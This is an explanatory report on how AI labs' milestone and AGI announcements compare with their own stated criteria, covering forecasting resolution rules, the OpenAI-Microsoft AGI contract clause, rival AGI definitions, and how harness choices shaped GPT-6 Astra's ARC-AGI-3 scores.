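# How often AI labs' milestone announcements meet their own stated criteria

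## What does it mean for an announcement to meet its criteria?

AI labs, the companies and company divisions that develop the most advanced AI models, regularly announce that one of their systems has reached a milestone, such as matching human experts at a task, solving an open mathematical problem, or learning to do AI research by itself. The largest such claim is to have reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI as capable as people across most tasks. AGI has no agreed test, so this claim can be hard to assess. For example, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a September 2026 briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026).

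A milestone announcement is a public statement, by a lab or someone who officially speaks for it, that a system has reached a named capability. For example, a lab might announce, "Our model reads X-rays as well as radiologists do," and outsiders could start checking that the same day. The forecasting platform Metaculus defines a prediction as a statement about what someone thinks will happen, where the outcome is still uncertain. "Our model will read X-rays as well as radiologists by next summer" is a prediction, and it can't be called wrong until the summer has passed. Any record of how labs' claims turn out should include both, because an old prediction is sometimes the only place where a lab wrote down what a later announcement was supposed to mean.

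One way to start judging whether a new announcement will hold up is to look at how earlier ones fared. Forecasters call the share of past cases that had a given outcome the base rate, and the set of cases the reference class. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman gives an example in McKinsey Quarterly. While writing a textbook with a team, he asked a colleague how similar teams had done. The colleague estimated that 40% had failed and that finishing took seven to ten years. The similar teams are the reference class, and 40% is the base rate of failure.

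Some base rates are better guides than others. If 5% of a population has red hair, a person drawn at random has a 5% chance of having it. But if North Korea tested a long-range missile in 5% of past years, 5% is only a starting point for estimating the chance of a test next year, because the tests depend on political decisions. The example is from Beck's *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?*, and AI announcements look much more like missile tests than like red hair. The base rate also depends on which class of cases is used. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a forecaster could have noted that US inflation had passed 5% in 15 of the previous 73 years, or in none of the previous 30. Beck recounts that the logician John Venn described the trade-off in 1876, which is that a narrower class resembles the case at hand more closely but soon has too few cases. For AI labs, a class that includes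 both mathematical proofs and claims of AGI has plenty of cases with little in common, while a class limited to claims of AGI has very few.

Before counting anything, though, somebody has to decide what counts as a success.

### Criteria, and the people who apply them

Forecasters have had to think about this more than most because their predictions are scored. Their questions come with resolution criteria, the written conditions for deciding whether an event counts as having happened. *Mantic Monday*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a betting market on whether Iran's supreme leader would be "out of power". The criteria covered resignation, detention, and being prevented in any way from fulfilling his duties. Read literally, that last condition might include being stuck in an elevator for half an hour. Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract, in that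 two people who have read them carefully should not expect different things.

The resolver is whoever applies the criteria. Administrators do this on Metaculus, a staff member does it on the betting exchange Kalshi, and the holders of a cryptocurrency vote on its rival Polymarket. Astral Codex Ten reports that after traders had bet over $100 million on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit, Polymarket's voters changed sides several times over one ambiguous jacket before settling on No.

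Good criteria leave little for a resolver to interpret. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend a test from the psychologist Philip Tetlock: could a genuine clairvoyant say definitely whether the event had happened? One question they list as hard to settle by this test is whether an AI will exhibit a goal that its human creators did not supply. The clairvoyant could see everything the AI did and still not know how to answer, because nobody has said how to tell one goal from another. More ordinary words can be unclear too. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling cultured meat. Near the end of 2021, it was still unclear what "restaurant" and "regularly sell" meant, and an arbiter had to work out the terms after the fact.

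In AI, the usual way to avoid such arguments is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. ARC-AGI-3, for instance, consists of small turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. But a model's score also depends on the harness, the software around the model that sets its tools, its memory and what it sees between steps. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with a harness that lets the model carry forward only its own written notes, and 99.9% with one that preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. Press reports then compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored with the first harness. The Next Web, in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, admitted to making this comparison itself and gave the like-for-like scores as 62.7%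 and 7.8%, which is still a very large jump.

How much the harness matters in general is less settled. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a coding benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in one harness and 55.4% in another. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), also on coding, found a much smaller effect. It tested three models in three harnesses each. Accuracy barely changed for two of the models, and the harness accounted for 0.3% of the variation in whether a run solved its task. But one of those two models, GLM-5.3, varied by 13.5 percentage points across harnesses on the broader work tasks of *Harness-Bench* (2026). The effect evidently depends on the kind of task as well as the model.

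ARC-AGI-3 may be close to the worst case for scores that depend on the harness, because its games require a player to remember what it worked out many moves ago. OpenAI explains in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the record once it grew too long. Keeping the reasoning, and summarising the old record instead of deleting it, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. A criterion such as "at least 50% on this benchmark" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the harness.

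### Three comparisons

"Did the announcement meet its criteria?" can mean three different things, depending on whose criteria one has in mind.

The first possible standard is the lab's own earlier criterion. Applying it tests the lab's consistency, by comparing what it said a word would mean with how it later used the word. The lab chose the criterion and often judges whether it has been met, so a pass may not convince outsiders.

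One can also check the announcement against a test that someone other than the lab designed and, ideally, ran. This provides more information about the system, but the test may not measure what the lab announced. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, and it repeated the point when Astra got such a score.

Finally, an announcement can be compared with the wording of a forecasting question. Some questions are capability-based, meaning they depend on what a system demonstrably does, while others are announcement-based and depend on what a lab says. A Kalshi market whose rules appear in Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* is announcement-based. A company must officially and explicitly announce that it has "achieved, attained, reached, or developed" AGI, and phrases such as "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" do not qualify. The rules do not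 address what the system can do. A Polymarket question on OpenAI, copied in Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027*, also accepts a statement from "an official representative". By contrast, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) requires developers to have devised, tested and announced the system.

An invented example shows how much the three can differ. In January a lab, Northgate, writes that it will call an AI "researcher-level" once the AI finishes at least 80% of 200 week-long projects from the lab's own backlog without human help. In June the AI finishes 166 of them, or 83%, and Northgate announces "the first researcher-level AI". The announcement meets the criterion Northgate set in January.

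A university group keeps a separate set of 50 research projects. Experienced human researchers complete 70% of them. Northgate's AI falls well short of that, completing 26, or 52%. Perhaps the backlog projects all drew on code that the AI already knew well.

There is also a forecasting question about whether Northgate will announce before July that it has built an "automated AI researcher." The rules exclude weaker phrases such as "researcher-level," so the June announcement does not count. If Northgate's chief executive says in an official statement a few days later, still in June, "Yes, we have built an automated AI researcher," the question resolves Yes, even though the AI has not changed and still completes 26 projects out of 50.

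People who argue about whether Northgate "really did it" may agree on every one of these facts and simply have different comparisons in mind.

### Four outcomes

Within any one comparison, an announcement can have four outcomes.

- A *strict match*: the result meets the criterion as it stood before the announcement. Northgate's 83% against its January bar of 80% is one.
- A *narrowed match*: the result meets only a criterion that somebody defined or reduced at or after the announcement. Suppose the AI had finished 83% of the coding projects on the list but only 60% of the whole list, and the June post had claimed "researcher-level performance in coding".
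- *No match*: a criterion existed, the result falls short of it, and no reduced version is on offer that the result would meet. The 52% against the human researchers' 70% belongs here.
- *Cannot be judged*: no criterion existed, either beforehand or alongside the announcement. This would be Northgate's position if it had written nothing in January and had published only a video and the word "researcher-level" in June.

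The difference between the first two depends on dates, so it matters a good deal whether a record of the earlier wording survives. A narrowed match need not involve bad faith. The parties to the cultured-meat bet presumably thought in 2016 that the meaning of "restaurant" was clear. But a narrowed match is weaker evidence, because a lab that picks its criterion after seeing the result can pick one that the result meets.

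It is harder to decide what belongs in the last group, because labs have often said something beforehand. Tetlock's clairvoyant provides a test. If a clairvoyant could not tell from the lab's earlier words whether the milestone had arrived, those words were an aspiration rather than a criterion. A clear criterion with no published evidence is a different problem, because readers can still apply the criterion once somebody releases the evidence.

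Leaving out the announcements that can't be judged raises the apparent success rate. If 6 announcements out of 20 meet their criteria, 4 do not and 10 never had any, the success rate is 30% among all announcements and 60% among those that anyone could check. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only the second will probably take it for the first. Metaculus leaves out similar cases when it scores forecasts. It resolves a question as Ambiguous when the facts are too unclear and annuls it when the question is defective, and it doesn't score the forecasts in either case. That is fair to the forecasters, who may have had no hand in writing the question. But a lab chooses the words of its own announcement, so any vagueness is part of what we want to know about.

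The futurist Ray Kurzweil's record provides a real example, though it concerns predictions rather than announcements. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong had nine volunteers grade 172 predictions that Kurzweil had made about 2009. They rated the predictions true or weakly true in 42% of assessments, false or weakly false in 46%, and could not decide in the rest. Excluding the undecided assessments raises the true share from 42% to about 48%. A second group of volunteers was harsher, with 30% true and 57% false, and the same exclusion raises its true share to about 34%.

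The choice of grader matters far more than this. Kurzweil judged 102 of his 108 predictions correct in one assessment and 127 of 147 in another. Luu regraded a published list for which Kurzweil's admirers claimed 86% accuracy and found 7%. The facts alone cannot explain a gap that wide. One commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that a charitable reader can count a vague prediction as a hit where an uncharitable one counts it as a miss. That would make vagueness a problem even among the predictions that people feel able to grade.

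Only about an eighth of the assessments of Kurzweil's predictions were undecided, so dropping them caused limited distortion. The undecided share could well be larger for claims about AGI, which has no agreed test, and dropping a larger share would distort the result more. Dropping undecided claims also favours labs that never write down a criterion, because only labs that do can record a miss.

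## How have labs defined AGI, and who was to decide when it was reached?

In its April 2018 charter, a short statement of principles for its mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI attached no test to the definition and named nobody to judge whether a system met it. That may be normal for a mission statement, but a billion-dollar deal soon depended on this definition.

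### From mission to contract

In July 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI (2019) announced that it would cover its costs by licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Brockman explained in Fortune (2019) that the licences would help pay for building AGI. The deal excluded AGI. If OpenAI ever achieved it, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the lab's technology, according to Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026).

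The 2019 announcement gave a more demanding description of AGI than the charter did. An AGI would master a field of study "to the world-expert level", and more fields than any one human, like a combination of Curie, Turing and Bach. A system somewhat better than the typical accountant, programmer and paralegal might meet the charter's definition without being a world expert in anything.

The contract itself defines AGI in almost the same words as the charter. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* quotes the definition from the 36-page document, which became public years later as an exhibit in the trial over Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

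OpenAI, which wrote the definition and built the systems, was also to decide whether they met it. Musk, who co-founded the lab, alleged in a complaint republished by HackerNoon that the licence made OpenAI's board responsible for determining when it had attained AGI. Fortune (2025) likewise reported that OpenAI alone could decide.

Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early, since a declaration could end or change Microsoft's rights. Musk alleged instead that the board was too slow to declare it. He suggested that OpenAI might already have built AGI, in a system called Q*, and that Microsoft kept its access because the board hadn't declared the system AGI. The definition was so loose that it would have been hard to prove either of them wrong.

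By 2023, the companies had apparently agreed on a profit test for AGI, which sounds easier to measure than the charter's definition. Willison quotes a summary of reporting by The Information, which had seen documents that OpenAI gave to investors. Under that year's agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, or about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this test as an addition to the charter's definition, although many people took it as a replacement. If The Decoder is right, a system had to pass both tests, and the charter's vague wording still applied.

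The profit test was also inexact. It concerned the ability to generate $100 billion in profit, so someone would have had to estimate the future profits of a company that was losing money and did not expect its first annual profit until 2029. It also measured something quite different from general intelligence, since a company can earn $100 billion from one narrow product or earn nothing from a fully general system that it gives away.

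### Six months of the expert panel

On October 28, OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement with Microsoft under which OpenAI could no longer decide alone that it had reached AGI. An independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration OpenAI made.

A lot of money depended on the panel's verdict. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until that verification or through 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its cloud service, Azure, also lasted until AGI. Its rights to use the models and products themselves no longer depended on AGI. They ran through 2032 and covered any models built after AGI.

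The panel could act only after OpenAI declared AGI. It could have rejected a premature declaration, which Microsoft reportedly worried about, but it could have done nothing if OpenAI never made one, which was Musk's complaint. The new terms did give OpenAI a reason not to wait, since its payments to Microsoft would otherwise continue.

The companies did not say who would be on the panel, what criteria it would use, or what AGI meant, as The Decoder pointed out in *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*. In a joint podcast, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft's, Satya Nadella, made clear that they did not share a definition of AGI or a timeline for it. Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August, according to The Decoder.

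Four months later, on February 27, OpenAI (2026) published a joint statement with Microsoft to reassure people that a new partnership with Amazon changed nothing between the two companies. The companies said that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it, remained the same. They did not repeat the definition, so a reader could not tell from the statement whether the $100 billion condition still applied.

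Then, on April 27, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", but with a cap on the total. The percentage is 20%, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. Brockman confirmed it in September 2026, when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. He answered that the term no longer had a contractual trigger attached to it (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

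The provision for the panel therefore lasted six months. Neither company named a member in these announcements, and there is no public sign that the panel met or that OpenAI asked it to verify anything. By the time Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era, no outsider had a formal role in checking the claim. Axios reported that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether the new model, GPT-6 Astra, qualified.

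### What the charter's definition leaves open

A user who wanted to decide would probably start with the charter, and would have to make several choices that OpenAI never made publicly.

One question is which work counts and how to add it up. In an economy of 100 workers, for example, sixty might cook, build and care for people for $30,000 a year each, while the other forty work in offices for $100,000 each. If an AI outperformed people at all of the office work and none of the rest, it would have mastered 40% of the economy's work measured by workers, but 69% measured by wages ($4 million of $5.8 million). It would have mastered most of the work only if measured by wages.

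Whether an AI meets the definition can also change after it arrives. If competition between AI providers cut the price of office work by 90%, the same work would cost $400,000 a year instead of $4 million, while the cooks, builders and carers would still earn $1.8 million between them. The AI's share of the economy would fall from 69% to 18%, even though it was just as capable. To avoid this, whoever applies the definition would have to fix the value of each kind of work at some date, much as statisticians fix a basket of goods to measure inflation.

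The charter doesn't exclude physical work, but many people assume that it does. When Fortune explained the October 2025 agreement, it gave OpenAI's definition as a system that can perform "most economically-valuable cognitive tasks as well or better than a human". If only cognitive tasks count, the AI in the example may have mastered all the relevant work. Fortune's version is also easier to meet because it accepts a system that only equals humans and doesn't require autonomy.

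Anyone defining AGI must also choose which humans the AI has to outperform. An AI that does each office job better than 60% of the people who hold that job outperforms the typical worker but not the best ones. The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* criticises the definition in OpenAI's charter as unclear and asks what "most people" means. But the charter's "most" applies to the work, not to the people. An AI that beats most people at all work would be very different from one that beats all people at most work.

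It is also unclear what counts as outperforming someone. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who popularised the term AGI, has used Astra and finds that it does only things he could do himself, but faster. An employer who pays by the hour might well count that speed as outperforming him, but Goertzel says the system still lacks a creative spark.

"Highly autonomous" could mean that the AI finishes a month's accounts without help, or that it runs the accounting department for a year and decides for itself what needs doing. If an accountant had to spend ten minutes checking each month's accounts, people would disagree about whether the AI was highly autonomous.

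Someone also has to measure whether a system meets the definition. The Daily Star asks whether anyone can do so before the system is in use across the economy, and what happens if laws or ethical concerns slow its adoption. For example, an AI might diagnose illnesses better than doctors in a country that allows only doctors to diagnose. The result would then depend on whether the measure counts the work the AI could do or only the work it does. OpenAI's benchmark for economically valuable work, GDPval, could answer part of the question, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* notes that OpenAI left it out of Astra's launch materials.

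On any reading, OpenAI's definition excludes a chess program and includes a system that does every job better than the best person in the world. For the wide range of systems in between, even someone who knew everything about a system would have to ask OpenAI what the definition meant before deciding whether the system met it.

OpenAI's other descriptions of AGI are less helpful. *Our vision for the future of AGI*, on its website, refers to "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". In an April court filing against Musk, OpenAI (2025) called AGI "artificial intelligence with the ability to outperform humans", which, taken literally, would include the chess program. Both are passing descriptions of the mission, not considered definitions, but they give a lab that wants to claim success several wordings to choose from.

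### Definitions that can be scored

Some researchers have tried to define AGI better. The word tends to conflate how many kinds of task a system can do with how well it does them, and it helps to separate the two. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that a pocket calculator is superhuman at one narrow task, while the first large language models could attempt almost anything but did it badly. People who care mostly about breadth may think AGI arrived long ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that "we got AGI when we started to have language".

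*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, puts breadth and performance on separate scales. A system can be narrow or general, and in either case it has one of these levels of performance, with a Level 0 for things that aren't AI at all:

| Level | Performance needed |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled human, or somewhat better |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
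| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans |

"Levels of AGI," a 2023 paper by Google DeepMind researchers, settles some of what OpenAI's charter leaves open. It compares AI systems with adults who have the relevant skill, so an AI translator is measured against people who can translate. The tasks are cognitive ones, including learning new skills, and a system doesn't need a robot body. Autonomy is rated on a separate scale. A system qualifies if it can do the tasks, whether or not anyone has put it to work, so one that can diagnose illness counts even in a country where only doctors may diagnose. The paper defines several levels of AGI rather than a single threshold, and it placed the chatbots of the day at Level 1. But it doesn't list the tasks to test, so two people who agree on the percentile cutoffs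 can still assign a system different levels by testing different things.

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and colleagues chose the things to test in *A Definition of AGI*, which they published in October 2025. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, they borrow from a long-established psychological theory of what human intelligence consists of. They divide it into ten abilities:

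- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Each ability is worth 10% of the total, and a system that scores 100% counts as an AGI. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both fell well short when the researchers tested them, and were particularly weak at storing new long-term memories.

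This definition is a big improvement because anyone can apply it and argue about the details of the result. The equal weights are debatable, though. A system with full marks for everything except storing memories would score 90%, which suggests it is nearly an AGI, even though it would forget each day's work by the next. The total also doesn't measure how much of the economy's work a system can do, because the definition deliberately concerns human-like ability and not economic value.

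ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI-3 games, takes a third approach, based on the work of its co-founder François Chollet. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill with enough training data. Chollet instead measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and the amount of practice it gets. On this view, an AGI can learn things outside its training data about as efficiently as people can. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, went further, telling Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than humans have and would still learn and reason much better.

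No score on the games amounts to AGI, though. Chollet's rule of thumb is that AGI will be here when people can no longer come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI. That rule would be difficult to use in a contract, because someone might always come up with another such task later.

These definitions can disagree about a single system. Suppose the AI from the imaginary economy, which does every office job better than 60% of the people who hold it, stores nothing from one day to the next and needs a thousand games to learn what a person picks up in five. It may be AGI by the charter, if one measures the value of work by wages and compares the AI with typical workers. On the DeepMind scale, its performance at office work is Competent, but it probably isn't a Competent AGI, because it learns new skills so poorly. It can't score more than 90% on the ten abilities, and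 it falls far short of ARC Prize's definition.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, mostly avoids the term AGI and prefers "powerful AI". He predicted that it could arrive "as early as 2026", as *OpenAI has an AGI problem* recounts. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It could use a computer in all the ways that a remote worker can, and work on a task for hours, days or weeks without supervision. Millions of copies could run at once, each working many times faster than a person.

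This description is much more detailed than the charter's, and outsiders could check parts of it, such as whether a system can work for a week unsupervised. But the essay gives no test for being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in those fields, and Amodei did not say who would judge. If Anthropic announced that it had built powerful AI, people could still disagree about whether the system matched the description.

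### Does AGI need a test?

A lab arguably doesn't need an exact definition of AGI when it is only describing its mission. Brockman now calls AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", which is close to how the term began, even if it sounds evasive. In the 1990s, when AI research was out of fashion, a small group of researchers who still wanted to build thinking machines used the term to name their shared goal. They expected machines to pass the human level eventually, and Goertzel calls that level "an arbitrary point". Its exact location may not matter much to a mission, which only needs a direction.

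An early test for AGI could also have been a bad one. AI researchers used to treat chess and Go as signs of real intelligence, and changed their minds once programs won at them. If OpenAI had written a precise test in 2018, it might have spent years working towards the wrong goal. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) keeps AGI in the mission without defining it, and says that OpenAI must be ready to update its positions as it learns more.

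None of this helps when money or legal rights depend on what counts as AGI. Microsoft could not plan around a right that would end whenever OpenAI chose. The companies tried a profit figure, then a panel, and finally replaced the AGI trigger with a cap and dates that anyone can verify, such as the end of 2030. OpenAI said the April 2026 agreement provided certainty and predictability, but it also had other reasons to want new terms, including the freedom to sell its products through other companies' clouds.

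Unlike a contract, a milestone announcement such as Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" gives nobody a legal right, but customers and investors may act on it. Siegler argues that AGI has become a marketing term and that OpenAI has nothing to lose by using it as one. The second claim seems right as far as OpenAI's contract with Microsoft goes.

OpenAI made one other promise that depends on AGI, in its charter. If another project that shares its values and takes safety seriously comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI commits to stop competing with that project and start helping it. The charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger and leaves the specifics to case-by-case agreements. Before a rival could hold OpenAI to this promise, the two would have to agree on what success means.

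## Did GPT-6 Astra meet any stated test of AGI?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, without naming a test that would show whether it was an AGI. The definition in OpenAI's charter is too vague to settle the question. ARC-AGI-3 was the outside test that got the most attention, but its designers had warned that even a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. Astra therefore met no stated test of AGI, although it did something on ARC-AGI-3 that the designers had not expected AI to do so soon.

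### What people said in September

Before the launch, Altman called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" on the Sources podcast, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. He said that declaring AGI would have no significance, but also that AGI was "sort of" here, or "close, at least". At the end of August, Ledge.ai (2026) reported in *OpenAIアルトマンCEO、年末までに「AGIと呼べる」内部システムを持つ見通し* that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system that could be called AGI by the end of the year. That sounds like a different system from the one OpenAI was about to release.

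Brockman went further in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, where he said that "in some ways I would say we're into the AGI era now". He thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". At the launch briefing, he said that people might look back and decide that AGI arrived with Astra. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that he also called it "reasonable" to describe Astra as the first AGI. He said "I think we're there" but left readers to decide, and he didn't say yes when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI.

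OpenAI's written launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, does not claim that the model is AGI. It calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and uses "AGI" only in the names of benchmarks.

Whether this amounts to an announcement is a judgment call. OpenAI issued no declaration, but its president said at an official briefing that he personally thought AGI had arrived. His remark might well not count for a forecasting question that requires an explicit statement from the company, but it seems better to include it in a record of how labs' claims turn out. Otherwise a lab could keep its boldest claims out of the record by making them only in spoken remarks.

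Some journalists reported the claim as firmer than it was. The Next Web headlined its launch story *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). It wrote that Brockman told reporters Astra "qualifies", just before quoting him leaving that question to the reader. A month later, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* attributed the claim to the company. Journalists also defined AGI differently. Forlini described OpenAI's definition as covering "all economically valuable work", although the charter's word is "most", while The Next Web used "generally smarter than humans".

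Four days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived". Huang had no authority to speak for OpenAI, and he had an obvious interest in the claim because OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with another 400,000 on the way (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). It was his second such declaration of the year, as the title of TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* suggests. The first time, he cited the popularity of AI agents.

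### Does Astra outperform humans at most work?

The charter's definition is the nearest thing OpenAI has to a criterion of its own. It requires a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Astra works through a computer, so it fails if cooking, building and nursing count and one measures work by the number of people who do it. If only office work counts, the scores that OpenAI published at launch are the obvious evidence. These are some of the most relevant ones:

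| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best Claude model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% |
| OpenAI's data science tasks | 40.9% | 30.5% | 34.7% |
| OpenAI's database migration tasks | 63.9% | 42.7% | 57.8% |

The charter defines AGI by comparison with humans, but the table in the launch post gives no human scores, so it can't show whether Astra meets the definition. Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench would beat experienced office workers if they could finish 35% of the tasks, but would be far behind if they could finish 90%.

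OSWorld 2.0 tests how well an AI operates a computer, and OpenAI reports a "partial score", which gives credit for unfinished tasks. An AI that did 73% of every task but finished none could score about as well as one that finished 73% of the tasks and never started the others, though an employer would much rather have the second. OpenAI also used only the tasks that work without internet access, which leaves out much of what people do on computers.

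Even if Astra beat typical workers on every benchmark in the table, we would still need to know what share of paid work resembles those tasks, because benchmark designers don't choose tasks in proportion to wages. OpenAI's own GDPval would have helped with this, but OpenAI didn't include it in the launch.

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis included work of this kind in its own tests, with mixed results. The Next Web reports that Astra scored about 80 Elo points higher than its predecessor on long knowledge-work projects, but lower by roughly the same amount on a set of tasks weighted by economic value. Elo is a rating system from chess based on head-to-head results, and an 80-point lead means the higher-rated competitor should win about 61% of the time. The older model would therefore be expected to win about three in five comparisons on the economically weighted tasks, which weakens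 the case that Astra is the model that crossed an economic threshold.

There is even less evidence on autonomy. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra took roughly 40 minutes per OSWorld task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is some evidence that Astra can work without help for most of an hour, but little evidence about whether it could keep a company's accounts for a year.

The scores show fast progress, with Astra more than doubling its predecessor's result on AutomationBench. But Astra beat Claude Opus 5 by only 2.4 points on OSWorld and 3.8 on Agents' Last Exam. If scores like these make Astra an AGI, Opus 5 must have been very nearly one, so Brockman's reluctance to say which model crossed the AGI threshold makes sense.

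The claim therefore cannot be judged by the charter's definition. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that she does not believe Astra has achieved AGI, because there is no "sufficiently stable definition or measurement construct" for judging it. Her reason seems right, but it better supports the conclusion that nobody can tell whether Astra has achieved AGI.

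### The two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 avoids one of these problems, because ARC Prize tested people on it as well as AI. When the benchmark launched, people could solve all of its games. The best of the leading AI models at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to Buntz (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*.

Astra has two scores because ARC Prize used two harnesses. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and keeps only the model's own notes. The other, called the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning. It uses features that OpenAI offers to its customers, and it summarises the conversation when it gets too long. For example, a model in the standard harness might work out that a red tile opens a door and write that down. In the adapter, it would also have the reasoning that led to that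 conclusion, including the ideas it had ruled out.

ARC Prize repeated both runs at six reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model thinks before it acts. The table gives each run's score and its cost to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
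| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Reasoning effort hardly affects Astra's score with the adapter. With effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7%, 34 points above its best result in the standard harness. At that setting there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the benefit presumably comes from keeping a fuller record of the game. The adapter runs also cost less. In the standard harness, the runs with the least reasoning were among the most expensive, perhaps because Astra makes more moves when it hasn't worked out the game.

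People are still far cheaper than Astra. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed. Astra's best run cost about $19,000, which at those rates would pay for more than a thousand completed games, far more than the benchmark contains.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and calculated the median for each level only from those who finished it, so if anything the baseline overstates human efficiency. ARC Prize had predicted that AI would need more exploration than people even once it could win, and acknowledges that this was wrong. Astra met a clear standard that ARC Prize had set in advance, human parity in action efficiency. But it did so with the adapter, and the standard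 is for one benchmark, not for AGI.

The mismatched comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% also appears in OpenAI's launch table, although OpenAI explains in a footnote that it ran Astra with two settings changed. Of the 92.1 points between the two scores, 54.9 come from switching from Sol to Astra in the standard harness and 37.2 from moving Astra to the adapter. Comparing the two models fairly in the adapter would require a score for Sol there. In an earlier OpenAI experiment, similar settings raised Sol to 38.3% on the public games, which suggests that the gap would be much smaller than 92 points but still very large.

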